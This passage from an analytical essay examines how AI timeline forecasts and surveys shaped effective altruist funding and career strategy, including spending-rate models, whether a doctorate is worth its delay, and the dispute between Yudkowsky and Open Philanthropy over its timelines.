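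The model's inputs are fragile. It has about 40 adjustable parameters, and Cook wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". He based his figure for the available money on an estimate that effective altruists controlled $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the next month. Without Bankman-Fried's money, the community's wealth would have grown by about 6% a year since 2015, rather than the 20% Cook assumed. Cook and Corlouer had also tested growth of 5%, which lowered the recommended spending rate but left it above what funders were spending.

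They thought the model's biggest weakness was how it treated other people's research. If universities and companies would solve much of the problem anyway, a funder with decades to wait has less reason to spend heavily now. The model also assumes that the funder cannot delay AGI, although some of the influence the funder buys might help do that.

Readers of the forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* raised other doubts. One thought a 2% yearly discount for non-AI catastrophes was far too high. In a second version of the model, a community builds up its capacity and then uses it in a burst of direct work. A reader wondered if the model was refuted because this burst peaked after the single most likely year for AGI. The late peak is less strange than it sounds because these forecasts have long tails. On the curve with a 2040 median, the most likely single year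 is about 2027, but most of the probability comes later.

Cook later replaced most of the fixed inputs with ranges and looked for a policy that did well across all of them. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year, and the best two-stage policy was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates are still above 3%, but well below most in the table. A funder who is unsure about most of the inputs therefore gets a more moderate recommendation than one who assumes a single scenario.

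*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents a rival model in which the recommended spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even if AGI is likely to arrive soon. An earlier draft recommended much faster spending because it assumed that money left over after AGI arrived would have no value. Cook and Corlouer made the same assumption. A funder with nothing else to fund should spend all its money before AGI arrives, while one that also cares about global health has a reason to keep some. In both models, a funder that expects AGI sooner should spend faster.

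Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, then calculated how much a funder would gain by correcting a mistaken forecast. He compared a short forecast, whose median was 2027, to the Metaculus forecast of the time, whose median was 2039. A funder that switched from near-certainty in the later forecast to near-certainty in the earlier one, and changed its spending to match, raised its chance of success by about 40% in relative terms. Switching the other way raised it by about 20%. When success was hard, however, the largest gains came from correcting mistaken confidence in the short forecast.

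A funder who gives each forecast equal weight has a median date of 2030. Going from 40% to 60% confidence in the short forecast would move that median by roughly two years, but Cook found almost no benefit from adjusting the spending schedule in response. On this model, a funder should worry about being wrong by a decade and can mostly ignore small movements on a forecasting platform.

### A five-year doctorate or direct work now

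A student who starts a five-year doctorate in autumn 2026 will finish in 2031. Three of the five groups in Todd's 2025 review saw at least a 25% chance of AGI before then, while the other two, published AI researchers and the tournament superforecasters, saw a lower chance.

How much a doctorate would have to improve someone's work can be estimated roughly. If the yearly chance of AI arriving stays constant, a graduate in 2031 can expect the same number of useful years ahead as someone who starts work today, provided that AI has not yet arrived. The doctorate is then worthwhile if it multiplies the person's yearly impact by more than

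1 ÷ chance that AI has not arrived by graduation.

| Chance that AI arrives during the doctorate | Improvement needed in yearly impact |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |

Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20% in March 2026, so on his view the doctorate would need to make the student 25% more effective. Metaculus users' latest median forecast for general AI is November 2030, and a student who trusts it would need the doctorate to more than double their impact. These figures count only work done before AI arrives, and they slightly understate the gain needed because they ignore retirement. They also assume that the five years of study are useless, which overstates the gain needed for a student whose thesis is about AI safety, or who could leave early if the forecasts changed.

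Ord applied similar reasoning to writing a book, which he thought takes about five years to have an effect. If there is a 20% chance that the book comes too late, it keeps 80% of its expected value. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, so a 20% reduction may not change the choice. He guessed that an option taking five to ten years to produce results would remain the best about half the time after allowing for AI's arrival. His examples included doctorates, major career changes, new research fields and slowly rising through the ranks of government.

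Ord's supporting examples came from his own work. In 2009 he and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. He also nearly didn't write *The Precipice* because he feared that AGI was too close. These examples show that long projects can do a lot of good when there is time for them. They are weaker evidence about how likely a project is to have that time, since Ord could give them only because AGI had not arrived first.

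Earlier advice from 80,000 Hours put more emphasis on starting soon. Wiblin's 2017 case for beginning safety research early gave some people a reason to start at once. It was a weaker reason for any particular student to skip a doctorate, since on Wiblin's odds of about 10% the student would very probably have graduated in time.

The kind of work also matters. In a 2022 discussion on the EA Forum, one safety researcher said that with five years left, they would scale up the most promising existing methods despite their flaws. With ten, they would look for new concepts that others could scale up later, and with 20 they would mentor people and help build the field. The difference between 5 and 10 years therefore mattered a great deal to this researcher, much more than the difference between 20 and 25. Another participant thought that earlier dates favoured technical research over policy careers,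 because people in policy do most of their good after reaching a senior post.

Funders of training face the same choice on a larger scale. Forethought expects outreach to school and university students to be much less valuable if AI automates its own research by 2027 than if this happens in 2035 or 2045. The same applies to supporting candidates for junior political office, who need years to rise. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most valuable in the 2027 scenario.

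People can also overreact to an early median. One critic on the EA Forum described people who abandoned promising projects because the benefits would not peak until 2029, then spent months searching for something faster and often worse. They treated the median as a deadline after which nothing counted. But a project that peaks in 2029 may do some good in 2027 and 2028, and there is a 50% chance under the forecast that the AI milestone won't have been reached by the median date.

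### The discount on slow-acting causes

The possibility of early AI also lowers the expected value of slow work on other problems. A commenter in the 2022 discussion pointed out that a technology that takes 30 years to have an effect is less than half as important to someone whose median for AGI is 20 years. AGI would more likely than not arrive first, and it might solve the problem or cause a catastrophe that made the solution irrelevant.

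The median sets only an upper limit on what such a programme is worth. The exact discount depends on the chance that AI has still not arrived in year 30. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, a programme that pays off after *T* years keeps a fraction 2^(−T/m) of its value, where *m* is the number of years to the median:

| Years until the programme pays off | Value kept, median 20 years away | Value kept, median 40 years away |
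|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 92% |
| 15 | 59% | 77% |
| 30 | 35% | 59% |

A charity that distributes bed nets against malaria protects children within a year or two, so the discount hardly affects it. A 30-year programme to develop a new technology loses about two-thirds of its expected value with the earlier median and two-fifths with the later one. The discount cancels out when a funder compares programmes that take a similar time to produce results.

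In the table, the benefits end when AI arrives, an assumption that is often too pessimistic. If the programme would keep half its value in a world with advanced AI, the 35% becomes 68%. The share it would keep is hard to estimate, because it depends on how AI affects the economy, governments and the people the programme was meant to help.

Early AI can also raise the standard that slower causes have to meet. The same commenter noted that funders compare expensive biosecurity projects, such as better protective equipment, with what the money could achieve in AI safety. If the chance of AGI within ten years doubles, a safety measure designed for that period is worth about twice as much, and a biosecurity project has to be better to win the grant.

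Another participant thought that effective altruists should keep working on several problems even if AGI was likely by 2040. Many donors and workers are unwilling or unable to switch to AI, so other causes don't always compete with it for resources. Causes that produce results sooner also let people learn which methods work. This is a good argument for a movement to stay broad, but it is less useful to a funder whose money could go to AI or other causes.

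### Brundage's argument that timeline research is overrated

If small changes in a forecast rarely alter a decision, people may be putting too much effort into making forecasts more precise. Miles Brundage, who then worked on AI policy at OpenAI, argued this in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (July 2022). He agreed that the early surveys had been worth running, because they showed that many experts took the possibility of AGI this century seriously. But he thought a slightly better survey was unlikely to persuade anyone still unconvinced.

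He also thought most of the necessary actions were the same whenever AGI arrived. In his view, companies should assess the risks of their systems more rigorously and coordinate on safety, governments should begin serious regulation, and capable people should work in both. Plans for AGI in one year would differ from plans for AGI in 100 years, but he saw few differences within the range people debated.

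His experience at OpenAI supported this. Between 2020 and 2022 he and his colleagues were confident that AI would become much better at producing language and images. They were right, but knowing in advance did not help them prepare very much. They still had to study each system when it appeared, coordinate with other organisations and alert people who had ignored the forecasts. This is good evidence about forecasts a year or two ahead, when there is little time to train anyone or found an organisation, but weaker evidence about a student or funder choosing between a five-year project and a 20-year one.

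Many of the replies came from people facing such choices. The safety researcher who planned by deadline guessed that 25% to 50% of others in the field would also find better timeline forecasts useful for choosing what to study. Someone who helps build the effective altruism community reported saying about once a week that a decision about strategy or careers depended on AI timelines.

The strongest counterexample came from a commenter, who argued that some projects, such as funding a preferred AI laboratory or political campaigns, could absorb all the money effective altruists had. If AGI within ten years were twice as likely, it could be worth spending twice as much on these projects for the same result. Brundage replied that if he rewrote the post, he would probably include this as a prominent exception, along with technical research agendas. He still thought such a project might be worthwhile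 under later timelines, for example because it could shape public attitudes and policy.

Other critics accepted his view of timelines but rejected his list of safe actions. One guessed that most attempts to place well-meaning people at important AI companies had done more harm than good. This critic thought it important to distinguish a 1% chance of AGI by 2050 from a chance above 10%, but cared little whether it was one-third or two-thirds, and even less whether the chance by 2030 was 15% or 30%. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether AI risk deserves attention at all, but the 2030 estimate can change a funder's decision. If a project has to pay off by 2030 and breaks even at a 23% chance of AGI by then, a funder should support it at 30% and reject it at 15%.

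By October 2024 Brundage still believed that many of the right policies were fairly independent of the exact date, but he now thought that most policymakers would not act unless they saw the situation as urgent. He compared this with the many warnings about pandemics before COVID-19. If AI was in fact urgent, somebody had to explain credibly why. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he listed forecasting AI progress among his research interests.

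## Whether reliance on surveys made strategy too slow or too fast

By 2025 some critics believed that forecasts of long timelines had already done damage. To show that surveys harmed strategy, a critic has to show that someone gave them weight in a decision, that a better source would have given a different date, and that this date would have changed the decision. A foundation may cite a survey but decide on other grounds, or rely on one when every serious alternative gives much the same year. It may also believe the wrong year and still fund the right projects.

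The better source must also have been available at the time. A funder in 2018 could not have known how much ChatGPT would change researchers' forecasts. The same conditions apply to the opposite complaint, that people who replaced the surveys' dates with earlier ones moved too fast.

### Yudkowsky's charge

Yudkowsky (2025) made the most forceful case that strategy had been too slow, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He argued that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists in Oxford had held bad timelines, let them control funding and promoted them in public over better ones. His main example was Bio Anchors, which in 2020 put the median about 30 years away. As he remembered it, the leaders who disagreed with that date mostly expected AI even later. He objected equally to a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. Open Philanthropy staff had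 told him in person that both reports represented its view, and that his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), should expect it to base funding decisions on roughly those beliefs.

Yudkowsky had been making this criticism in private and published it so that the people he blamed could correct him. He asked whether anyone who expected AI sooner had been able, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, to direct substantial grants or put Open Philanthropy's reputation behind an earlier date. For him, it was not enough that staff could voice other opinions or post them on a forum.

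He also rejected the defence that Open Philanthropy had always conceded a 10% chance by 2036. He imagined a passenger on a ship that has struck an iceberg, urging the others towards the lifeboats. A few are starting to listen when a man in a much more expensive suit announces that, by his expert analysis, there is a 10% chance the ship could sink as early as the following week. On this view, Karnofsky's minimum, which the TOP100 survey had helped to support, did harm by making a calm response look like the expert one.

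Whether the announcement does harm depends on what the passengers already believe. The announcement slows down anyone heading for the boats, but if nearly everyone thinks the ship is sound, it should make some of them check whether it is. One person who replied to Yudkowsky thought the second case fit 2016 to 2020, when the vast majority of people believed AGI was a long way off and acted accordingly. The comparison also assumes that the ship is sinking, while Open Philanthropy was trying to work out whether it was.

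### How far the charge extends to the surveys

Yudkowsky blamed a compute model, which probably mattered more to Open Philanthropy than the surveys did. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* points out that six of the nine pieces Karnofsky linked in his 2021 summary table were Open Philanthropy's own analyses. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander expected Cotra's report to affect millions of dollars in funding. Karnofsky, who oversaw the grants, had written that her work lengthened his timelines because it weakened some arguments for early arrival, although he thought it might have shortened other people's.

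The medians from the surveys and from Cotra's compute model were only a few years apart. If planning around a date 30 years away was a mistake, a funder who used the 2016 or 2022 survey instead would have made the same mistake with a slightly later date. Open Philanthropy relied less on the surveys, so most of the blame for its grants lies elsewhere, but this doesn't show that the surveys were more accurate.

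Surveys had a more visible role in what outsiders were told. A 2017 report on existential risk, which Finland's foreign ministry produced with Oxford researchers, cited a 2014 survey of AI experts. The median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040, and superintelligence a 75% chance within 30 years after that. The report warned about the small sample, selection bias and the unreliability of subjective opinions. Oxford researchers were clearly using a survey to inform governments here, but 2040 was ten years earlier than Cotra's median, so the example gives limited support to a complaint that surveys put the dates too late.

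The researchers' own dates were earlier still. Ord answered Yudkowsky with the results of an exercise he had run in 2017 at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed. Well-known staff members, not including Bostrom, each drew a curve showing the cumulative probability of AGI over time, without seeing the others'. Their median years were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, also Ord's date. Will MacAskill confirmed that Ord had expected AGI in about 15 years, and said that he himself had been wrong about timelines at the time.

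Eight curves from one institute are too few to show what Oxford effective altruists believed in general, but they are strong evidence against the claim that a 30-year median was standard there. They also show that Ord's own median was 2034 by 2017, whereas the survey he cited in *The Precipice* three years later gave 2061. A reader who took a planning date from the survey would have chosen one 27 years later than Ord's 2017 median. That could have delayed some readers' decisions, despite Ord's warning about the figures.

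Other people may have deliberately kept early dates to themselves. In the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or regarded as senior advisers on AI. The hosts took early arrival seriously but insisted on secrecy, because they feared that others would decide AI was important to get involved in without recognizing that it was dangerous. This is one person's memory of a private event. If it is accurate, a better source existed for some decisions, but a student choosing a degree would still have found only the survey dates and, later, Cotra's report.

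### Whether the 30-year median controlled grants

A safety researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, which Open Philanthropy funded, accepted much of Yudkowsky's description. The researcher wrote that if one had to ascribe beliefs to Open Philanthropy as a whole around 2020, a median timeline of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin would be reasonable. But the researcher doubted that these beliefs much affected grants for technical research, because almost everyone preferred to prepare for earlier and more dangerous scenarios, which they thought were easier to influence.

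Yudkowsky suspected that researchers adapted their opinions to suit the funder. The same researcher replied that Open Philanthropy had tried hard to prevent this. The researcher had been frustrated when one of its employees refused to share a personal view for fear that grantees would copy it. The researcher admitted that some grantees might have conformed anyway.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had the impression that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding had targeted scenarios in which AI arrived in less than 30 years and the risk was above 10%, and that many staff members had believed in such scenarios or thought them easier to influence. He cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement that a 10% chance of AI arriving within 20 years was an important reason for prioritising it. Shlegeris wrote that the staff's AI safety work would have been massively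 different if they had done whatever was best assuming AI was more than 30 years away.

Both men could be right about their own part of the dispute. In the earlier two-project example, the project aimed at early AI was better once the chance of early arrival passed about 23%. A funder that puts this chance at 30% and one that puts it at 50% will both choose that project, but the second has a reason to spend its whole budget faster. Shlegeris's reply is therefore a better defence of which projects Open Philanthropy chose than of how much it spent. He also acknowledged that he had backed only some of his claims with evidence, and he gave no list of grants to support his estimate that most funding targeted early scenarios.

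Yudkowsky doubted that such grants helped. He argued that when a funder tells researchers that the danger is probably distant and small but that it will pay for some papers just in case, the papers tend to make matters worse. He attributed this partly to who gets funded and partly to researchers knowing what the funder wants to hear. Shlegeris called this a poor model of the staff's attitudes. Yudkowsky did not name any harmful papers that an earlier median would have prevented, so this part of his criticism is hard to test.

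The commenters discussed one grant whose size had little to do with timelines. According to one of them, Open Philanthropy wrote in its report on a grant to MIRI that it could have chosen any amount between $0.5 million and $1.5 million, and chose the lowest for signalling reasons. The commenter had also heard that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that Open Philanthropy worried about its own credibility. If this is right, concern about reputation cost MIRI up to $1 million, and a survey with an earlier median forecast might not have changed the decision.

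### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, also replied, referring readers to the view he had published in November 2021 in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. There he had defended Cotra's method as useful while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of it. His minimum for 2036 was still 10%, but he said he could sympathise with someone who put the chance as high as 40% or 50%.

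He had since raised his estimate to above 50% by about 2031. He accepted that his earlier view might count as a bad forecast, depending on how foreseeable the change had been. But he knew of very few people who had disagreed with it at the time and made similarly specific forecasts that now looked better. He credited Kokotajlo, with whom he had disagreed then, and found Yudkowsky's own statements too vague to compare.

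He mostly defended the decisions themselves. He compared a funder to a trader who works much harder on deciding whether to buy a stock and how to limit the risk than on fully forecasting its price. He had thought a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 was quite enough to justify urgent action. He had also spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five or three years left, and whether it was taking the best opportunities in each case.

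He thought following the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse decisions. As he remembered it, many of them wanted more money for alignment research and less work on policy. Some also wanted Open Philanthropy to measure its success by how much money it gave away and to fund anything that could plausibly use the money. He did not wish he had done more of this, even if AGI were only a year away.

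Karnofsky knows more about these decisions than almost anyone, but he is judging his own work. His argument about policy is still easy to check, because a shorter timeline favours whatever can help soon, which need not be technical research. His argument about money is a weaker answer to the charge of slowness, because a funder can spend faster without lowering its standards by hiring more people to find good grants.

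### Whether a better date was available

The critics' case holds only if someone had forecast an earlier date, for a good reason, before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo may come closest. He recalled that when Cotra's spreadsheet was new, he changed each input to what he considered a better value and got a median of about 2030, 20 years earlier than hers by the same method.

Yudkowsky argued that if the method can give 2030 or 2050 equally well, people must start with an intuition and look for inputs that match, and he counted this against the method. Kokotajlo agreed that people tend to do this, but said that working with the model had changed his intuitions. For a funder in 2020, his version showed that 2030 was a defensible answer, but not that his inputs were better than Cotra's. The case for his inputs became much clearer once there were better measurements of algorithmic progress.

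Open Philanthropy was also preparing an earlier estimate of its own. An engineer who worked on Davidson's model of AI speeding up AI research said its basic argument had been in a spreadsheet since at least December 2021. Davidson spent the next year adding features, collecting feedback and checking the results. The report was nearly final well before ChatGPT's release but came out about two months after it. Staff could therefore have used the argument more than a year before outsiders could read it. Some surveys were published after a similar delay.

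A funder relying on other respectable sources would have moved more slowly. In 2020, Cotra predicted that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected the largest runs to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Her figure for 2025 was more than three times their figure for 2050. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, another commenter similarly argued that Bio Anchors moved many effective altruists in the right direction, because in 2020 they had expected AI even later than the report did. The report's footnotes mentioned advisers who expected AI sooner, and Cotra shortened her own timeline substantially within two years.

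In 2023 a commenter on the EA Forum argued that safety researchers' own timelines were being neglected. The commenter had the impression that Open Philanthropy and the average funder had timelines two to three times longer than the median safety researcher's. The commenter suspected that funders explained the gap away by assuming that people entered safety research because they already expected rapid progress.

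The size of the implied gap depends on whose date is used as the funder's. Cotra's 2040 was 17 years away in 2023, which would put the researchers' median at about 2029 to 2031. Karnofsky's 2060 was 37 years away, which would put the researchers' median at about 2035 to 2041. The commenter also guessed that the middle 70% of safety researchers put the computation needed for AGI between 10²⁹ and 10³³ FLOP. Davidson's default of 10³⁶ FLOP was a thousand times the top of that range.

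These were one person's impressions, not poll results. The suspicion about self-selection was also partly reasonable, since safety researchers are self-selected. But the commenter proposed only that Open Philanthropy investigate why the two groups disagreed and devote at least part of its budget to the possibility that the researchers were right. If Shlegeris and Karnofsky describe the grants accurately, Open Philanthropy was already doing the second.

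No one has yet shown that the later dates were wrong, either. titotal pointed out that neither AGI nor the catastrophe Yudkowsky predicts has happened. Matthew Barnett noted that Cotra's definition of transformative AI required a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. He still considered a median of about 2050 reasonable by that definition, and put his own at about 2045. AI could do most office work well before it met that standard. A funder worried about an AI takeover might therefore have needed to plan for an earlier date than Cotra's, even if her economic forecast proves accurate.

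### The pace of spending

Open Philanthropy was already spending heavily on AI before Cotra's report, including $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, so her median cannot explain grants from that period. The TOP100 survey was available by then, but Karnofsky had given more weight to his advisers.

The rate of spending is harder to defend. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders in 2022 were spending more slowly than the model's recommended rate under any forecast. After Cotra shortened her timeline, a reader asked Open Philanthropy why it was considering spending its money over 20 or 50 years. The reader suggested adding a scenario in which it spent at least the AI portion in five to ten years, and knew of no change to its plans in response to earlier forecasts.

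The choice of period matters a great deal if AGI comes early. The table assumes that a funder starts in 2023, pays out equal annual instalments and earns nothing on the rest:

| Spending period | Share spent if AGI arrives in 2031 | In 2036 | In 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 80% | 100% | 100%, with nothing left after 2032 |
| 20 years | 40% | 65% | 100%, with nothing left after 2042 |
| 50 years | 16% | 26% | 54% |

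A funder on the 50-year plan would have spent only about a quarter of its money by 2036, the year for which Karnofsky had set his 10% minimum. If AGI arrives in 2050, a funder on the 10-year plan has no money for the final 17 years, when it would know most about the systems people were building. A 20-year plan spends 5% of the original sum each year, which is close to Cook's later, more cautious recommendation.

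In its review of 2024, published in March 2025, Open Philanthropy concluded that it had been too slow to expand its support for technical AI safety. This is better evidence than the recollections on either side, because the organisation was criticising itself and had access to its own records. But it does not show that the surveys, or even Bio Anchors, caused the delay.

An earlier median date in a survey published in 2022 would have had little immediate effect on the budget, because of the shortage of grantmakers that Cotra described that year. An earlier date in 2018 might have helped more, because it would have given Open Philanthropy a reason to start recruiting and training grantmakers four years sooner. The surveys would share responsibility only if they had discouraged that hiring. Karnofsky's 2016 argument is evidence against that, since he used the TOP100 survey to help justify giving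 AI a higher priority.

Yudkowsky also complained that Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest for essays that might change its mind about AI gave all its prize money to essays arguing for later dates or lower risk. The contest came after the period his charge covered, but it is still relevant to public messages because a large funder's prizes affect which arguments people take seriously. The judges' preferences or the quality of the entries could explain the pattern, or people who expected catastrophe may have been less interested in the contest.

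### 80,000 Hours and the concentration on AGI

Career advice moved in the opposite direction. In spring 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put most of its new effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It thought that AGI by 2030 was plausible, that the risks were large, and that few people were working on them relative to their size. It would keep its existing material on other problems available but produce much less new material on them.

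Some readers on the EA Forum objected that newcomers would lose one of the main introductions to effective altruism as a whole. Someone who might have found a career in global health or animal welfare through 80,000 Hours would now see mostly material about AI. How much harm the decision does therefore depends on whether other advisers take over the work 80,000 Hours stops doing, and on how many of its readers are suited to work on AI.

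The 2023 survey of researchers was consistent with the premise that arrival by 2030 was plausible, since it gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and about 25% by 2032. Its median was 2047, well within the working life of a student graduating in 2025. An adviser who gave most weight to the median might have kept recommending a broader range of careers, while one who thought early AGI especially dangerous might have narrowed the range based on the survey alone.

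Keeping the old pages limits the damage if AGI comes late, since readers interested in malaria or pandemics can still use them. But the advice in them will become outdated, and an organisation that wants to cover those subjects again will need staff who know them. A person who changed career on the advice to focus on AGI may find it harder to go back than the organisation does.

### The costs of acting too early

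Moving money to AI does the most obvious harm when the money would otherwise have gone to a cause with reliable results. If a malaria charity can save a life for $5,000, an assumed figure, then moving $10 million away from it means about 2,000 fewer lives saved. This calculation does not apply to money already set aside for AI, but a funder that spends such money too soon loses the chance to make better grants later. Nobody in the exchange with Yudkowsky named a programme in another field that had lost its funding because a donor expected AI to arrive early, so they left the size of the harm from diverting money unknown.

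At least one short timeline has proved wrong. In what MacAskill called the "Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017", a couple of leading safety researchers began arguing that AGI might be only five years away. The victories of DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero at board games had also frightened people. MacAskill thought the researchers were remarkably right about the importance of scaling up existing methods, but clearly too aggressive about the date. Many others at the time, including close advisers to people at Open Philanthropy, expected AGI in 10 to 20 years.

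A student who believed the five-year forecast and turned down a five-year doctorate would have had no doctorate by 2022, and AGI would not have arrived. Starting work at once could still have been the better choice if the student spent those years on useful safety research. MacAskill did not say that anyone gave up a doctorate because of the scare. The episode shows how someone could make such a mistake, but it gives little evidence of how often people do.

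The leader of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, complains in *Enough about AI timelines* about people who abandon projects that would peak in 2029. The essay adds that the faster projects that replace them may well have lower expected value, even over the same short period. This is a plausible account of how haste can waste time, but it comes from one observer, who gives no count of the projects involved.

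Early forecasts could also damage forecasters' credibility. A commenter who replied to Yudkowsky listed prominent sources that named 2027: Anthropic's prediction of a "country of geniuses in a data center", the essay series *Situational Awareness* and the scenario AI 2027. If these dates prove much too early, the commenter argued, Cotra deserves credit for resisting them. The commenter saw about a 55% chance that AI able to kill everyone and run the economy by itself would exist by 2037, which left later forecasts a good chance of being closer.

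The commenter applied the same test to Yudkowsky. In 2017 he had bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by January 2030, and his December 2022 remark about parents conceiving a child at that time suggested a median of about 2028. Both were partly jokes. Yudkowsky replied that his real answer to Cotra had been that neither of them knew, and that he had called her date too late only because people insisted on hearing which way she was wrong. His reply makes his position harder to refute and less useful to a funder, who has to decide how fast to spend.

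Yudkowsky disliked the title *AI 2027* because he thought it would attract attention but damage its authors' credibility once the year arrived. Kokotajlo replied that they would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had asked before publication, and that in hindsight *What Superintelligence Looks Like* would have been better. A colleague pointed out that the scenario was never a confident prediction, and that its website said so. Another participant saw little risk in the title. He or she argued that few people would hold the date against the authors if AI had advanced so far by the end of 2027 that nobody expected it to remain a normal technology, and that if it hadn't, the title *AI 2029* would not have protected them from criticism either.

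That disagreement cannot be settled yet, because 2027 has not begun. The loss could be larger than after earlier false alarms because many more people have heard the date. The speakers at the confidential talk in 2018, by contrast, risked little in public if they were wrong. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought people who expect AI that soon should say so loudly anyway, partly so that everyone can see they were wrong if it does not happen.
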